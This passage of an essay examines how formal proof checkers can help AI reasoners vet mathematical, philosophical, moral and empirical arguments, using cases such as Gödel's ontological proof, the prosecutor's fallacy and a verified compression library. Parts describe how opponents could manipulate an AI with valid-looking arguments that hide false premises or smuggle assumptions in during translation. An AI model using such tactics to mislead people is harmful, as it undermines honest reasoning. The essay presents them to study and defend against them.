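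The exposition had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the error when he read it. He was struck that the tool had proved the argument wrong rather than merely failing to follow it, which he calls "a much more powerful statement". The error was accidental and nobody had tried to hide it, so the case shows little about deliberate deception. But the proposed defence is meant for cases like this, where an AI system writes something plausible but false, an expert misses it, and formalization exposes it.

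A refutation depends on the translation just as a proof does. Lean can refute the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, but that doesn't refute the theorem itself. A counterexample is much easier to compare with the original claim than a long indirect proof of the opposite, because the reasoner can try it on that claim. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so a counterexample made of zeros doesn't apply to it. A prover that refutes a step should therefore report the particular case where the step fails, if there is one.

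### Requiring a proof, or weighing it

A reasoner could act on these verdicts by believing an argument only if a prover has turned it into a formal proof. Buzzard has followed something like this rule. In July 2026 a mathematician sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a conjecture associated with Alexander Grothendieck that had been open for 60 years. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics by AI and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. In less than five minutes he confirmed that the 1,076 lines compiled, that the theorem was the one claimed, and that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

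Buzzard could apply the rule with little effort because somebody else did the formalizing and Mathlib already had the definitions. A reasoner who has to translate each argument in a subject that no library covers will end up with no verdict much more often.

Sometimes a proof can be checked in Lean except for a theorem that it takes as a premise. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an argument that relied on a very deep theorem of number theory, which was not available in Lean. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the proof that this theorem implies the counterexample. People then had to judge only the theorem itself, which in this case number theorists already accepted. A complete formalization followed a month later and ran to 1.2 million lines.

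Some mathematicians don't regard even a complete Lean proof as knowledge. Proofs and Prompts includes an essay by Benjamin Friedman, who believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls his belief basically an appeal to authority, because he hasn't convinced himself by studying the proofs. An AI system that reruns the kernel itself relies less on authority than someone who reads a press release, but it still relies on the definitions and the software.

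The other rule is to treat a formal proof as one signal among several. Systems that must give an answer usually do this. In *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), Zhou, Staats and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each mathematics problem and translate them into Isabelle. They took the most common answer among the solutions that passed. On a set of school word problems, this beat a plain majority vote by more than 12%.

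Two systems from 2025 did something similar in Lean. *Safe*, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, tried to formalize and prove each step of a solution separately, so that a failure pointed to a particular step. *FANS*, by Yao, Wang and Zhang, turned each candidate answer into a theorem, tried to prove it, and used the result to help choose between answers. *FANS* improved accuracy by at most 1.9% on one set of competition problems and 8.3% on another, compared with a strong reward model (a model trained to score answers). The modest gains are unsurprising, because provers at the time failed on many true theorems, and a filter can't favour a correct answer that its prover fails to prove.

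The more recent systems in *Prove What You Can* and *FaithSieve* also combine formal proofs with a language model's own answers.

### What it costs to withhold judgment

An invented example makes the trade-off between the two rules clearer. A reasoner meets 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid arguments, and the following assumptions hold:

- The translator gets 90% of the arguments right. A mistranslated valid argument becomes a false formal statement, and a mistranslated invalid one becomes a true statement, for example because the translator added an assumption.
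- The prover proves 80% of true formal statements and refutes 50% of false ones.
- The kernel makes no mistakes.

Of the valid arguments, 900 become true statements, and the prover proves 720 of them. The other 100 become false statements, and it refutes 50. Of the invalid arguments, 900 become false statements, and it refutes 450. The other 100 become true statements, and it proves 80. The reasoner accepts what the prover proves, rejects what it refutes, and withholds judgment on the remaining 700 arguments.

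The table compares this policy with three others. In the first row, the reasoner asks only a model judge with GPT-5.5's measured rates. In the third, it also tests each translation before using it, which discards 80% of the wrong translations and 20% of the right ones. In the last, it asks the model judge about the 700 arguments that the prover left open.

| Policy | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Valid rejected | Invalid rejected | Withheld |
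|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 789 | 267 | 211 | 733 | 0 |
| Proof or refutation required | 720 | 80 | 50 | 450 | 700 |
| The same, with checked translations | 576 | 16 | 10 | 360 | 1,038 |
| Proof or refutation, otherwise the judge | 901 | 205 | 99 | 795 | 0 |

Requiring a proof or refutation cuts false acceptances from 267 to 80, and also checking the translations cuts them to 16. With both checks, however, the reasoner has no verdict on more than half of the arguments, including 414 valid ones. The translation check prevents 64 false acceptances but loses 144 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if believing a bad argument does more than about 2.25 times as much harm as believing a good one does good. The harm could easily exceed that threshold for a lemma that hundreds of later proofs will use, but it probably doesn't for a casual question.

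The policy in the last row makes the fewest mistakes among those that always give a verdict, 304 compared with 478 for the judge alone. But of the 306 arguments that the prover left open and the judge accepted, only 181 (59%) are valid, because the prover has already proved most valid arguments. The true figure might be lower, since arguments the prover can't settle may also be harder to judge. A reasoner that uses this policy should record which of its beliefs are backed by a proof and which only by the judge's approval.

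A stronger prover would not make acceptances more reliable in this example. If it proved every true statement, the reasoner would accept 900 valid arguments and 100 invalid ones, still nine to one. Only better translation would improve that ratio. With 1% of translations wrong and the original prover, the reasoner would accept 792 valid arguments and 8 invalid ones. Recent translation error rates for textbook statements are about that low, but an opponent's arguments may well be harder to translate.

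A failed proof search is stronger evidence that an argument is invalid when the prover is stronger. With the 80% prover, 280 valid arguments and 920 invalid ones end without a proof, so a failed search multiplies the odds that an argument is invalid by about 3.3. If the prover succeeded only 26% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on *ProofBench*, the factor would be 1.3, and a failure would be almost no evidence of invalidity. At 99%, the factor would be about 8. These factors assume that the reasoner has not also looked for a refutation. If the 80% prover has looked for one and found none, the factor falls to about 2, because many of the invalid arguments would have been refuted.

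A failed proof is some evidence that an argument is invalid, but it doesn't establish that. How much it should lower the reasoner's confidence in the argument depends on how often the prover succeeds on valid arguments of the same kind. The reasoner can estimate this rate by testing the prover on known valid arguments from the same field.

The case for withholding judgment also depends on where the arguments come from, and it is much stronger against an opponent. If an opponent supplied most of the 2,000 arguments, 1,800 might be invalid. In that case, about 25% of the arguments the judge accepted on its own would be valid. Requiring a proof would raise this to 50%, and checking the translations would raise it to 80%.

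But an opponent can also exploit this caution to make a reasoner ignore a sound argument, by presenting it in a form that is hard to translate or among so many others that the proving budget runs out. And some decisions can't wait for a proof. When there is time, the reasoner can keep unresolved arguments and try them again with a larger budget or a newer prover. For the theorem that AlephProver failed to prove four times, the eventual proof cost only $38 more than the original limit.

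## Philosophical arguments

Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, so anyone who trusts a formal proof can usually believe the theorem. People often disagree about the premises of a philosophical argument, but a proof checker can still show whether the conclusion follows from them. Researchers have tested how much this helps with arguments about God and morality.

### When a word changes its meaning

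Llama 3.1 405B often gave way to equivocation in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Here is a small case:

1. All feathers are light.
2. Nothing light is dark.
3. Therefore no feather is dark.

Crows have dark feathers, so something is wrong. "Light" means "not heavy" in line 1 and "pale" in line 2. A translator who misses this will use one predicate (a formal property) for both:

```
theorem feathers {Thing : Type}
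    (Feather Light Dark : Thing → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Feather x → Light x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Light x → ¬ Dark x) :
    ∀ x, Feather x → ¬ Dark x :=
  fun x hx => h2 x (h1 x hx)
```

Lean accepts this theorem. If the translator uses two predicates instead, the conclusion no longer follows, and a single crow's feather is a counterexample.

| Meaning of "light" | Line 1 | Line 2 | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
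| "Not heavy" in both lines | True | False | Valid |
| "Pale" in both lines | False | True | Valid |
| "Not heavy", then "pale" | True | True | Invalid |

Lean checks only the formal text, so it can't determine which reading is intended. The argument fails on all three, but a careless reasoner could still accept it after judging both premises true from their English wording and seeing that the version with one predicate passes Lean's check. The reasoner can prevent this by writing down what each predicate means before judging any premise.

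In philosophy, people may disagree about whether a word has changed its meaning. An example is the argument that every law has a lawgiver and nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver. A critic will say that "law" means a command in the first premise and a regularity in the second. A believer can answer that the regularities of nature are commands too. Someone translating the argument into formal logic has to use either one predicate for "law", which accepts the believer's reading, or two, which accepts the critic's.

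### Gödel's ontological argument

Ontological arguments are attempts to prove that God exists from definitions and abstract principles, without relying on observation. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. In 1970 he showed it to Dana Scott in confidence, and Scott soon presented a slightly altered version at a seminar (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*).

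The argument calls some properties "positive" without defining the word. "Necessarily" means in every possible world, and "possibly" means in at least one. Scott's version, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, set it out, has five axioms and three definitions:

1. Either a property or its opposite is positive, but not both.
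2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Definition: a God-like being has every positive property.
4. Being God-like is positive.
5. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
6. Definition: an essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its properties.
7. Definition: a thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something has that essence in every possible world.
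8. Necessary existence is positive.

The conclusion is that a God-like being necessarily exists. The proof has three steps.

Suppose there were a positive property that nothing could have. A property that nothing can have implies every property, including its own opposite, so by line 2 the opposite would also be positive. Line 1 rules that out. Every positive property, including being God-like, therefore belongs to something in some possible world.

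A God-like being in such a world has only positive properties, because if one were not positive, its opposite would be, and the being would have the opposite instead. Positive properties are positive in every world, so any God-like being in any world has all of this being's properties. Being God-like is therefore an essence of this being.

Finally, the being has necessary existence, since that is positive. So something God-like exists in every possible world.

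*Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2013) reports that automatic provers derived this conclusion from Scott's premises. Another program found a model of the premises, a single world containing a single God-like being, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are true.

### A contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

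The definition of essence in Gödel's own 1970 manuscript leaves out the requirement that a thing has its essences, which makes the premises contradict each other.

This is because nothing is different from itself. The property of being different from oneself therefore implies every property, and by the shorter definition it is an essence of everything. For a thing to have necessary existence, something would then have to differ from itself in every possible world, so nothing can have necessary existence. But necessary existence is a positive property, so this contradicts the first step of the proof, which showed that every positive property could belong to something.

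People had discussed Gödel's ontological argument since the early 1970s without noticing the contradiction that the prover Leo-II found in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they took a long time to understand the machine's refutation. According to Benzmüller and Scott, the philosopher Robert Adams had come close. He saw that a property nothing can have would be an essence of everything and that undesirable conclusions followed, but he did not describe the premises as inconsistent. Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed the contradiction.

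This is the best evidence that formal checking can catch errors in philosophy that experts miss. But checking validity alone would not have caught this error, because Lean would accept proofs from the manuscript's contradictory axioms both that God exists and that God does not exist.

### What else the premises prove

Scott's premises are consistent, but they imply that nothing could have been otherwise, a consequence called modal collapse that many philosophers reject. Suppose it rained in Paris today. The God-like being then has the property of being such that it rained in Paris today. In every possible world, a God-like being exists and has all of this being's properties, so it rained in Paris today in every world. The same reasoning works for any truth. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out the collapse in 1987, and *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that a prover quickly confirmed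 it.

A prover cannot settle whether modal collapse counts against Gödel's argument. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted it. Other versions of the argument change the premises to avoid it, most simply the one in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022).

The proof also doesn't depend on what "positive" means in ordinary language. Benzmüller and Scott rewrote the axioms for negative properties and proved that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. It has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, with the labels exchanged. They also proved, from a repaired version of Gödel's original axioms, that no being has all the negative properties. The two results don't conflict, because they start from different premises.

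### Choosing the logic

The last step of the proof also depends on a symmetry rule that the summary above assumed. In modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, a world may be possible from one world but not from another. The proof shows that a God-like being exists in some world possible from ours, and that one exists in every world possible from that world. To conclude that one exists in our world too, the proof needs the rule that if that world is possible from ours, then ours is possible from it.

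Without the rule, the conclusion doesn't follow. Benzmüller and Scott describe a counterexample with two worlds, in which the first is possible from the second but not vice versa. All of Scott's premises hold, yet only the first world contains a God-like being.

Lean has no built-in notion of necessity, so anyone formalizing an argument that uses one has to define it and choose its rules. Benzmüller (2026) did this in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translating 30 files from Isabelle with Claude's help. A program confirmed that all 548 pairs of original and translated statements matched, and Lean listed the assumptions behind each theorem. The list for Scott's main theorem included only one rule about possible worlds, symmetry, and the contradiction in Gödel's manuscript could be derived without any such rule.

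These lists show what a particular proof used, which may be more than the theorem needs. For example, the first Lean proof of the contradiction relied on the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic step happened to use it.

The comparison of statements worked because the original was already formal. No program can compare a formal statement with Gödel's handwritten notes in the same way. This matters for one of his axioms, which says that two positive properties together make a positive property. A footnote in the manuscript extends the axiom to "any number of summands", and the usual formal version covers every set of positive properties, including sets with one member or none. Benzmüller shows that, with this version, the possible existence of a God-like being follows from two axioms. The derivation uses those two cases, and it fails if the axiom covers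 only sets with at least one member. He suspects that Gödel did not intend this result.

Research on translating ordinary arguments automatically has concentrated on simpler logics. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) surveys work that uses language models, including for fallacy detection and legal reasoning, and finds that the field still has no agreed definition of the task. First-order logic, the target in that survey, lets a writer generalise about things but not directly about their properties, and Gödel's argument generalises about properties throughout.

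### A discovery that came from the translation

An older ontological argument shows how a translation can mislead even the people who wrote it. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued roughly as follows. We can conceive of something than which nothing greater can be conceived. If it did not exist in reality, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same thing existing. So it must exist in reality.

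Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalized this in 1991 with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- If that thing does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

The third premise ensures that there is only one greatest thing, so that it makes sense to speak of "the" greatest.

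When Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the ontological argument to the prover Prover9, it found a proof that used only the second of the argument's three premises. They published this in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011). The following year, Paweł Garbacz pointed out problems with their translation of the argument into Prover9's language. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta accept that the translation was not fully faithful. Prover9's language has no phrase for "the so-and-so", and their substitute used the same formula for two different things. With a better translation, Prover9 needed all three premises.

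They had meanwhile built their own one-premise argument, inspired by Prover9's proof, and they still consider it valid. It works because in their logic nothing can be greater than "the greatest thing" unless there is such a thing. The second premise therefore already contains the first, so the shorter argument only appears to assume less.

### Valid arguments that assume their conclusion

An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Such an argument can be valid, so a proof checker can accept it. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, used the PVS proof assistant to look for this fault in several formal versions of Anselm's argument.

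One version of the ontological argument includes the premise that if a thing does not exist in reality, something is greater than it. This is logically equivalent to saying that if nothing is greater than a thing, it exists in reality, which obviously assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

Rushby proposes three tests for such premises:

- Given the other premises, the suspect premise is equivalent to the conclusion.
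- It becomes equivalent once one adds a mild further assumption.
- It supplies exactly what the proof still lacks after all the routine steps.

Every version he examined had a premise that met at least one of these tests. He also describes how to construct such an argument deliberately, which amounts to this:

1. Choose any description, such as "perfect island".
2. Assume that we can conceive of something that fits it.
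3. Decide to conclude that such a thing exists in reality.
4. Work out the missing premise, which is that anything fitting the description exists.
5. Replace the description with a definition and reword the premise until the conclusion is hard to see.

The monk Gaunilo, a contemporary of Anselm, mocked Anselm's argument by using the same reasoning to argue that a perfect island must exist. A modern persuader could construct a similar argument for any conclusion, and Lean would accept it every time. An AI system could defend itself by automatically using a prover to try to derive each premise from the conclusion and the other premises.

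However, Rushby admits that the test raises false alarms, sometimes flagging the harmless premise that we can conceive of a greatest thing. He also quotes a deeper objection from Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter, that the premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion, so it is odd to complain that these do. Rushby answers that the conclusion should at least be well hidden, since otherwise the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts it. How well it is hidden is a matter of judgment. In *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, Rushby (2022) later finds that a second argument by Anselm becomes trivial once one takes the axioms of modal logic into account.

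### Moral arguments

A moral principle might bind an AI system as well as a person if it followed from premises that every rational agent must accept. The philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to have found such a principle. In outline, he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Nobody can act without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary and claim a right to them. Each agent can base this claim only on being an agent, and so must grant the same right to all others. The resulting principle is to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as one's own.

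In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalized Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, using a combination of logics and formal steps that correspond to his own. The provers revealed some hidden problems. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes these problems as minor and says the work fixed them.

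*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes building AI systems whose ethical reasoning rests on this kind of proof, since Gewirth's principle would bind any person or AI if his argument is accepted. But the proof can't make anyone accept its premises. An agent can agree that it needs freedom to act but deny that this need gives it a right to freedom, and Isabelle would find no error in that position.

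Other moral theories can have equally valid formal versions. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements Immanuel Kant's theory in Isabelle. It represents a plan of action as a circumstance (being short of cash), an act (making a false promise) and a goal (getting easy money). The system derives that lying is wrong, and it reproduces Christine Korsgaard's solution to a dilemma that philosophers had debated for decades. If Gewirth's theory and Kant's ever led to opposite conclusions about what to do, a proof checker could confirm both derivations but could not determine which to follow.

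### Vague words

Moral and political arguments use many words without sharp boundaries, and such words cause trouble even when their meaning doesn't change. For example, someone could argue that a man with no hairs on his head is bald, and that one more hair never turns a bald man into one who isn't, so a man with 100,000 hairs is bald.

Lean accepts this argument by the same kind of induction that failed for the horses. The conclusion is false, so a premise must be false, and the second is the only plausible candidate. But in Lean's standard logic, denying it means there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends. Some philosophers accept this and say we just don't know the number. Others conclude that ordinary logic doesn't suit vague words and use a different logic, in which the argument may fail. Lean's result is correct for the predicate it was given, but it is an open question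 whether any such predicate matches the English word "bald".

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Nobody concludes from the argument about baldness that hairy men are bald. People reject a premise instead, which is a legitimate response to any valid argument. If three premises imply a conclusion, then the falsity of the conclusion and the truth of any two premises imply that the third is false, and the same formal proof supports both inferences.

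In probability theory, the chance that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't be greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A reasoner who is 95% sure of each of four premises should therefore be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. If the reasoner is still 99% sure that the conclusion is false after weighing everything, their doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99%, so at least one premise must have a probability of about 75% or less. Validity rules out being 95% sure of every premise and 99% sure that the conclusion is false, but it doesn't determine which of these beliefs should change.

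This differs from dismissing an argument because its conclusion is unwelcome. A reasoner who rejects a premise has to reject it everywhere, including in arguments whose conclusions it likes. Someone who thinks it might not have rained in Paris today must reject at least one of Scott's premises or the logic, and can then no longer use them together to prove that God exists. The reasoner also needs independent reasons to be confident that the conclusion is false. Most people have plenty of evidence that a man with 100,000 hairs isn't bald, but their moral intuitions about unfamiliar cases may be much less reliable.

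### What a certificate of validity is worth

Anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion". In mathematics, a reasoner can catch this by fixing the theorem and the permitted axioms in advance. In philosophy, the arguer chooses the premises, so an opponent can always produce an argument that passes Lean's check. If the reasoner treats passing the check as evidence for the conclusion, it is worse off than it would be without a checker.

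The reply is that formalization makes an opponent write down a bad premise that could otherwise have gone unstated, so the reasoner can ask whether it is true. Formalization helped in this way with Gödel's definition of essence and Anselm's premise about greatness. In both cases the benefit came from examining the premises, not from the existence of a proof.

People may remember the proof and forget its premises. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in their first report that critical discussion of the axioms "remains a human responsibility". News organisations around the world then covered their work. One account, in Why Evolution Is True's *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists* (2013), says that Gödel's axioms can be written as equations, "And that means they can be proven." This is backwards, because the proof assumes the axioms.

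An AI system can guard against this mistake more easily than a newspaper reader can. A program could store the conclusion of a philosophical argument only with its premises and the logic it used, so that the system keeps "Scott's axioms and symmetry imply that a God-like being exists" and never just "a God-like being exists". The system would still have to judge whether the premises are true, and a language model judging them could be as easy to mislead as one judging proofs. An opponent might also hide a false premise among 50 true ones, or get a model to add it during translation, as GPT-5 did when it invented axioms.

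### Firm commitments

Sometimes a reasoner will find no bad step in an argument and no premise it can confidently reject, yet the conclusion will be that it should do something terrible. One defence is to decide beforehand never to take certain actions, whatever anyone argues. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, includes some rules of this kind. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, much of the document consists of broad principles, but it also introduces hard constraints.

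Such a rule can be justified without finding the flaw in any particular argument. Suppose one in 1,000 convincing arguments for some catastrophic act is correct, and the reasoner can't tell which. Always refusing is then the better policy unless acting on the correct argument would do more than 999 times as much good as acting on an incorrect one would do harm. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the true share may be even lower because opponents have good reason to produce incorrect arguments for such acts.

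A commitment about actions also lets the reasoner admit that it has no answer to an argument, keep looking for one, and even come to believe the conclusion, without acting on it. The policy of ignoring every surprising argument doesn't allow this.

Commitments have drawbacks too. They don't protect beliefs, so they don't help against a false lemma or a misleading argument about history. Whoever writes them has to foresee which actions to forbid, and if a rule turns out to be wrong, the reasoner will follow it until somebody changes it. An opponent can also argue that a rule doesn't apply rather than that it is mistaken. If the rule forbids helping to build weapons, the opponent will say that the device is a tool. The reasoner then still has to judge an argument about the meaning of a word, so firm commitments work best for actions that are easy to recognise.

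## Empirical claims and models of the world

A firm rule about actions doesn't help a reasoner decide whether a drug works or whether a suspect is guilty. Arguments about such questions depend on measurements, which a proof checker takes as given, just as it took Scott's axioms. It can certify only that the conclusion follows if the world matches the model and the measurements are right.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

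Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and the test wrongly matches an innocent person one time in a million. A prosecutor tells the jury that the suspect has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent.

The prosecutor has confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent. Suppose the region has ten million innocent people and one culprit, who certainly matches, and that before the test everyone was equally likely to be guilty. About ten innocent people would match, along with the culprit. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a matching person is guilty is

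1 / (1 + 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/11

Here is the calculation in Lean, with the false-match rate as a premise:

```
theorem guilt (rate : ℚ) (h : rate = 1 / 1000000) :
    1 / (1 + 10000000 * rate) = 1 / 11 := by
  subst h
  norm_num
```

The symbol `ℚ` stands for the fractions, and `subst` replaces `rate` with the number from `h`. If the prosecutor changes 1/11 to 999,999/1,000,000, the proof fails, so the checker rejects the inference to near-certainty.

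Now suppose the laboratory sometimes mixes up its samples, so that the actual false-match rate is one in ten thousand. About 1,000 innocent people would match, and the chance of guilt would fall to 1/1,001. Lean certifies this calculation as well as the first, but it cannot determine which premise about the laboratory is true.

Showing that a laboratory's false-match rate is very low takes a lot of testing. A laboratory that processes 30,000 samples from people known not to match, without a single false match, can be about 95% confident that its rate is below one in ten thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million samples, again with no false matches.

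The number of possible culprits matters just as much. If other evidence had narrowed the search to eleven equally likely suspects, one of them guilty, a match would make guilt about 99.9% likely even at the worse error rate. The prosecutor's conclusion would then be roughly right, but only because of evidence missing from the original argument.

A reasoner who is unsure of the rate can ask for a theorem that covers a range. If the rate is between one in a million and one in ten thousand, the chance of guilt in the original case is between 1/1,001 and 1/11. This range is less precise than either calculation but much more likely to be true of the actual suspect.

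### What can be checked and what has to be observed

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, that the units agree, and that the probability calculations are correct. It can also help find contradictions. Only observation can establish whether the data are accurate, what caused what, and how well a model fits.

If a drug's dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a patient who weighs 70 kilograms should get 350 milligrams. Lean's ordinary numbers carry no units, but if the translator gives masses and volumes different types, Lean will reject a formula that adds milligrams to millilitres. If a nurse weighs the patient in pounds and types 154 into a field for kilograms, however, the units in the formula still agree, and Lean will confirm a dose of 770 milligrams, more than twice the right amount.

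Causal assumptions are harder to inspect than a patient's weight. Here are some invented death rates for another drug:

| Patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 30% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 5% | 10% |
| All patients | 25% | 16% |

Patients who took the drug did better than the others among both severe and milder cases, but worse overall. The arithmetic is correct, and the overall result reverses because 80% of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, compared with 20% of the others.

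Whether the drug saves lives depends on why more of the treated patients were severely ill. If doctors gave it mainly to people who were already very ill, and the patients were otherwise alike, the drug saves lives and the overall figures are misleading. But if the two groups were equally ill at the start and the drug itself turned mild cases into severe ones, the overall figures are right and the drug kills people. Lean could verify a derivation of either answer from the matching causal assumption. To choose between them, somebody has to find out when the doctors recorded how ill each patient was, or run a randomised trial.

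Measurements also make contradictions more likely. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times a fixed resistance. Suppose one reading is 2 volts at 1 amp and another is 4.1 volts at 2 amps. The first implies a resistance of 2 ohms and the second 2.05. If a translator enters the law and both readings as exact premises, the premises contradict each other, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement from them.

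The remedy is to state each reading as a range. If both voltages are accurate to within 0.1 volts, the resistance lies between 2 and 2.1 ohms, and Lean can prove that a current of 3 amps needs between 6 and 6.3 volts. That prediction still assumes that Ohm's law holds at 3 amps, which it won't if the resistor overheats.

### Formal checking in physics and economics

A formal statement about physics can look right and have no physical content. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,019 proof tasks from a textbook on quantum computing, gives the example of a particle that starts from rest and moves with constant acceleration a. The exercise is to show that the distance it travels grows with the square of the time. A translator can define the distance as ½at² and then prove that it is ½at². Lean accepts this proof, even though it assumes the result it was supposed to derive. A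 faithful version starts with an unknown path whose acceleration is always a and derives the formula from that.

Yin and colleagues think physics is more exposed to this error than mathematics, because physicists often use the same words for an object and the mathematics that describes it. They found a similar fault in an existing benchmark, where one task was to prove that a quantum algorithm gives the right output. The formal statement assumed how the algorithm's circuit behaves on simple inputs instead of describing the circuit itself, so the proof was trivial.

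Even the faithful version leaves out the step of checking whether the model fits the object, which a proof assistant can't do "even in principle", as they put it. With an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a fall of 490 metres in ten seconds. A skydiver falls only about 300 metres in that time, because air resistance makes the acceleration far from constant.

Formal checking can still correct physics where the reasoning is mathematical. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper about a theory with a second set of Higgs fields. The theory makes sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit, and the 2006 paper gave a condition meant to hold exactly when that limit exists. Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition even though the energy has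 no lower limit, and verified it in Lean.

Tooby-Smith had expected the paper to be correct and chose it because it looked easy to formalize. As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first serious error in a physics paper that formalization has exposed. The error affects only cases on the border between stable and unstable, so it probably did little harm to later work. This was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize, so other papers may well contain similar errors, but we can't tell how many from one case. The Lean version labels its inputs separately from its derived results, which makes it easy to see what remains for experiment, such as whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields.

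*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to formalize papers on the border between economics and computer science. The project had found no fatal mistakes, but it had found several minor ones, some unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs, which the language model replaced. These are errors in deriving results from an economic model. A theorem about how rational bidders behave in an auction can pass every such check even if real bidders behave differently.

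### A program that Lean proved correct

Software should be the easiest part of the world to prove things about, because a program is already a formal object. Early in 2026, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new version, lean-zip, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original (De Moura, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, 2026).

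The theorem is narrower than the phrase "proved correct" suggests. A program that never made a file smaller could satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no ordinary compressor would produce.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another Claude agent attacked the program. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it knew the code had been verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. It found two faults elsewhere but no memory faults in the verified code, a much better result than C programs of this kind usually achieve.

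One was in the part of the program that opens ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program didn't check this figure against the file's actual size, so it tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. Anyone could use such a file in a denial-of-service attack, to shut down a service that opens archives. Nobody had written a theorem about this part of the program.

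The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store some data, the runtime reserves space for the data plus 24 bytes. The largest size a 64-bit computer can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to that makes the sum wrap around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program write far more. Lean (2026) lists a fix in its release of 14 April.

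Neither fault makes the theorem false. The first concerned behaviour that nobody had specified, and the second arose because the theorem describes an ideal computer whose runtime always works. So even with software, the model did not fully match the world.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to what AI systems do in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three things:

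- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would predict the load on each line, and the specification might be that no line ever exceeds its limit. Without a world model, a verifier could prove things about the commands the system sends but not about what happens to the grid.

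The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and they show how errors in the model would weaken it. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, which take less than 17 minutes at one step per second. To be 99% sure of a whole day at that rate, ε would have to be below about one in 8.6 million. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience with the model, because the proof can't supply it, just as a laboratory has to measure its false-match rate.

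In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees of this kind won't be available soon for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

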